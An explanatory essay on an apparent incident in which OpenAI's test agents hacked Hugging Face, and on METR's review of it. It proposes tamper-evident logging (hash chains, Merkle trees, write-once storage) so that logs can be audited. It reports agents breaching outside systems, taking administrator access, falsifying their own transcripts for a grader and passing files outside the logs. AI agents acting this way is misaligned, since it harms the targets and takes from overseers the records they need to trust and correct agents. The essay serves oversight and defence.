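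OpenAI also set the scope of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the review covered 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier warning signs from training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised these terms and the short time the researchers had.

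OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers affected some of its decisions while drafting the report.

The reviewers began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained of gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts on their third visit, including some they already had. It selected these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, which left it less room to choose what the reviewers saw.

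To test whether its set of transcripts was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This test is good at detecting large gaps but not small ones. If OpenAI had withheld ten transcripts, and those agents had posted as often as the others, a sample of 100 would have missed all ten nearly half the time. METR also expected some gaps for innocent reasons, so one unmatched message would have been only weak evidence of withholding.

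The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and some tried to falsify them. METR found that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed one command when the machine had run another. All the false entries it found were small and obvious trials, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had provided the records, the people who explained them and the model that analysed them. The reviewers could not have proved that nobody at OpenAI had edited a transcript before they arrived. That does not make METR's findings wrong, and OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

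### How long other developers took to disclose

The agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack seven days later and told the public the next day. It took three months to disclose the signs its own team had seen in May, an admission Metz and Stone reported on 26 August in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, after tests going back to April. The earliest events were therefore at least three months old, compared with OpenAI's eight days, but it is unclear how much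 of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

Google can't be compared in the same way, because there seems to be no published account of a similar incident there that gives the dates of both the event and its discovery.

METR itself took about five months to disclose a different kind of incident. Outsiders stole one of its API keys in March, and METR reported the theft in a post dated 31 August (METR, 2026). It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

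A long delay in disclosing an incident gives people more time to change the logs, though it is not evidence of a cover-up. Until the developer discloses the incident, nobody outside knows to ask for the records, and routine deletion may remove some of them. Depositing evidence with an outside party is therefore most useful before anyone knows there has been an incident, whatever the legal deadline for reporting one.

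### Could an insider blame an agent?

Sharp and Rhyne had to invent a hacker, but after the attack on Hugging Face, a dishonest engineer at an AI developer could steal data and claim that an agent did it. There seems to be no public case of this, so the rest of this discussion is hypothetical.

An employee could plausibly blame an AI agent for their own misconduct, because agents have done similar things and may use the same machines and accounts as people. The investigation might also be gentler, since colleagues may treat an agent's misconduct as an engineering fault. Schneier asked in August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI. The employee may hope that nobody looks for a human culprit at all.

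In the simplest version, the engineer types the commands on a test machine and says nothing until somebody notices. Investigators would then look for a transcript containing those commands. Finding none would be only weak evidence against the engineer, because transcripts can have innocent gaps. Most of the transcripts METR read were missing a small amount of activity, partly because some of the agents' machines had reset.

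A more careful engineer would add the commands to a real agent's transcript. To expose this, investigators need a second record of what the model wrote. The servers that run the model generate the text of an agent's commands, so if they keep their own log and a different team holds it, investigators can check whether the model ever produced the commands. They can also use the model's weights to calculate how likely it was to write each part of the transcript. A passage typed by a person would often have an unusually low probability, though the engineer could avoid this by asking the model to draft the passage.

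The hardest case to detect would be one in which the engineer had set up an agent that actually carried out the theft. The transcript would be genuine, so the evidence against the engineer would be in the agent's instructions, the tools and passwords it received, and the record of who started the test. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the prompts and instructions in the Hugging Face case, and any investigation of an agent should do the same. Investigators should get these records from someone other than the engineer who ran the test.

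### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log can expose an engineer who adds commands to a transcript after the testing software has written it. The simplest kind uses hashes, short values that can also show whether two copies of a file differ. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes, and changing one letter of the data produces a very different result.

In a hash chain, the software calculates a hash for each entry from the new entry and the previous hash:

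h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. If someone alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, every hash from 400 to 1,000 changes.

A hash chain does not stop a competent insider. Anyone who can rewrite the log entries can usually rewrite the hashes too, and a laptop can recalculate a million of them in about a second. The new chain would be consistent, so a reviewer who saw only that chain would find nothing wrong.

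The developer therefore has to deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with another party. A reviewer can later recalculate the chain from the full log and compare the result with the deposit. If they match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry covered by the deposit since it was made. To cheat, an insider would need two different logs with the same hash. Finding them by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make, even if the insider wrote both logs.

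A deposited hash does not protect entries written after it. If the software sends a hash every ten minutes, an insider has up to ten minutes to alter a new entry unnoticed. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents would take about 27 actions in that time. More frequent deposits shorten this period and add almost no data, since each is only a few dozen bytes.

A hash also reveals almost nothing about a long transcript, so the developer can give it to an auditor, a regulator or even a competitor. Short entries are riskier, because someone could guess "test passed", hash the guess and see whether it matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

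Attackers may also break into the organisation that holds the hashes, as METR's stolen key shows. But they would learn nothing useful from the hashes, and destroying them would achieve little if two other organisations held copies. Depositing full transcripts with three organisations would be much riskier, because the transcripts may contain working attacks and stolen passwords.

### Merkle trees

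A hash chain is slow for checking a single entry. To connect entry 400 with the last hash in a log of a million entries, a reviewer has to recalculate every hash from that entry onward, which requires all the later entries. The developer may not want to hand them over, and may have good reasons if the log is confidential.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values. It repeats the pairing to get two values and then one, called the root, which the developer deposits.

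To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the developer gives the reviewer the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reviewer hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4. Combining that with the hash of entries 1 and 2 gives the hash of the first half of the log, and combining this with the hash of entries 5 to 8 gives the root. If the computed root matches the deposited root, the reviewer knows that entry 3 was in the log without having seen the other seven entries.

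Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. For the 1.2 million message-board entries that METR received, a proof would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

If OpenAI had deposited a root with someone else each hour in July, METR could have checked that every transcript it received was unchanged since the root covering it was deposited. METR could have done this without trusting OpenAI's word or seeing any transcript outside its scope.

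Such a proof shows that an entry was in the log, but not that the reviewer has received every relevant entry. To help reveal missing entries, the software should number the entries and deposit the total with the root. The reviewer can then ask to see entries chosen at random by number. If the developer cannot produce 1 per cent of its entries, a request for 300 would include none of the missing ones only about 5 per cent of the time. The developer could refuse to show an entry because it was confidential, but it would have to tell the reviewer that it was refusing.

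A dishonest developer could also keep two versions of the log and deposit their roots with different organisations. Each organisation would find its own version consistent. The organisations can detect this by comparing roots, which takes seconds but only happens if someone is assigned to do it.

### Write-once storage and separate accounts

Hashes can show that a log has changed, but they cannot restore the original, so a developer also needs a copy that insiders cannot delete. At Ubiquiti, for example, a hash chain could have proved that records were missing but could not have recovered them.

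Write-once storage prevents files from being altered or deleted until a set date. Some cloud services offer a weaker form, in which chosen administrators can lift the restriction, and a stricter form, in which even the account's owner cannot. A developer worried about insiders needs the stricter form. The developer should also check who holds the encryption keys, because anyone who can destroy them can make the files unreadable without deleting them.

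Storing the write-once copy costs little. If a developer tests 50,000 agents and each transcript contains 5 million tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, the total is 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The more serious drawback is that if an agent copies a live password or somebody's personal data into its transcript, the developer can't remove it from the copy until the set date. The developer therefore has to limit who can read the copy and replace any exposed passwords quickly.

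The copy should also be kept in a separate account owned by a team outside research. The test machines need permission to add entries to this account, but not to read, change or delete anything there. Nobody should administer both accounts, and the password for the log account should not be stored anywhere the test machines can reach.

METR notes that by 19 July agents had administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's machines, which probably made it possible for them to edit or delete messages on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that anyone changed the messages in a way that affected its findings, but it had no earlier copy to check against. If the messages had gone to a separate write-once account as the agents wrote them, METR would not have had to rely on its judgement of what the agents probably did.

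### Missing events and false entries

None of these methods can reveal an event the software never recorded. OpenAI's agents sometimes passed files to one another through outside services, and the copy of the message board did not include those exchanges. An employee can also run a test with logging switched off, or run it five times and keep only the best result.

The developer can make unrecorded tests harder to hide by requiring researchers to get a number from the custodian before starting each test. The system that runs the models should block any test without a number. If somebody takes five numbers and files one log, the custodian can ask about the other four. A researcher could still disguise an informal first try as ordinary use of the model.

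Entries that are false from the start are harder to detect than later edits. If an agent or an engineer makes the software record the wrong command, the software will hash the false entry, add it to the chain and store it permanently, and a reviewer will find that every hash matches. The false entries METR found would have passed this check because the agents falsified the commands as they ran and did not edit the log later.

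To catch a false entry, the developer needs a second record that whoever wrote the first cannot access. The computer that hosts a test machine can record which programs ran, and network equipment can record what data left the building. Investigators can compare these records with the transcript, much as Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with its own.
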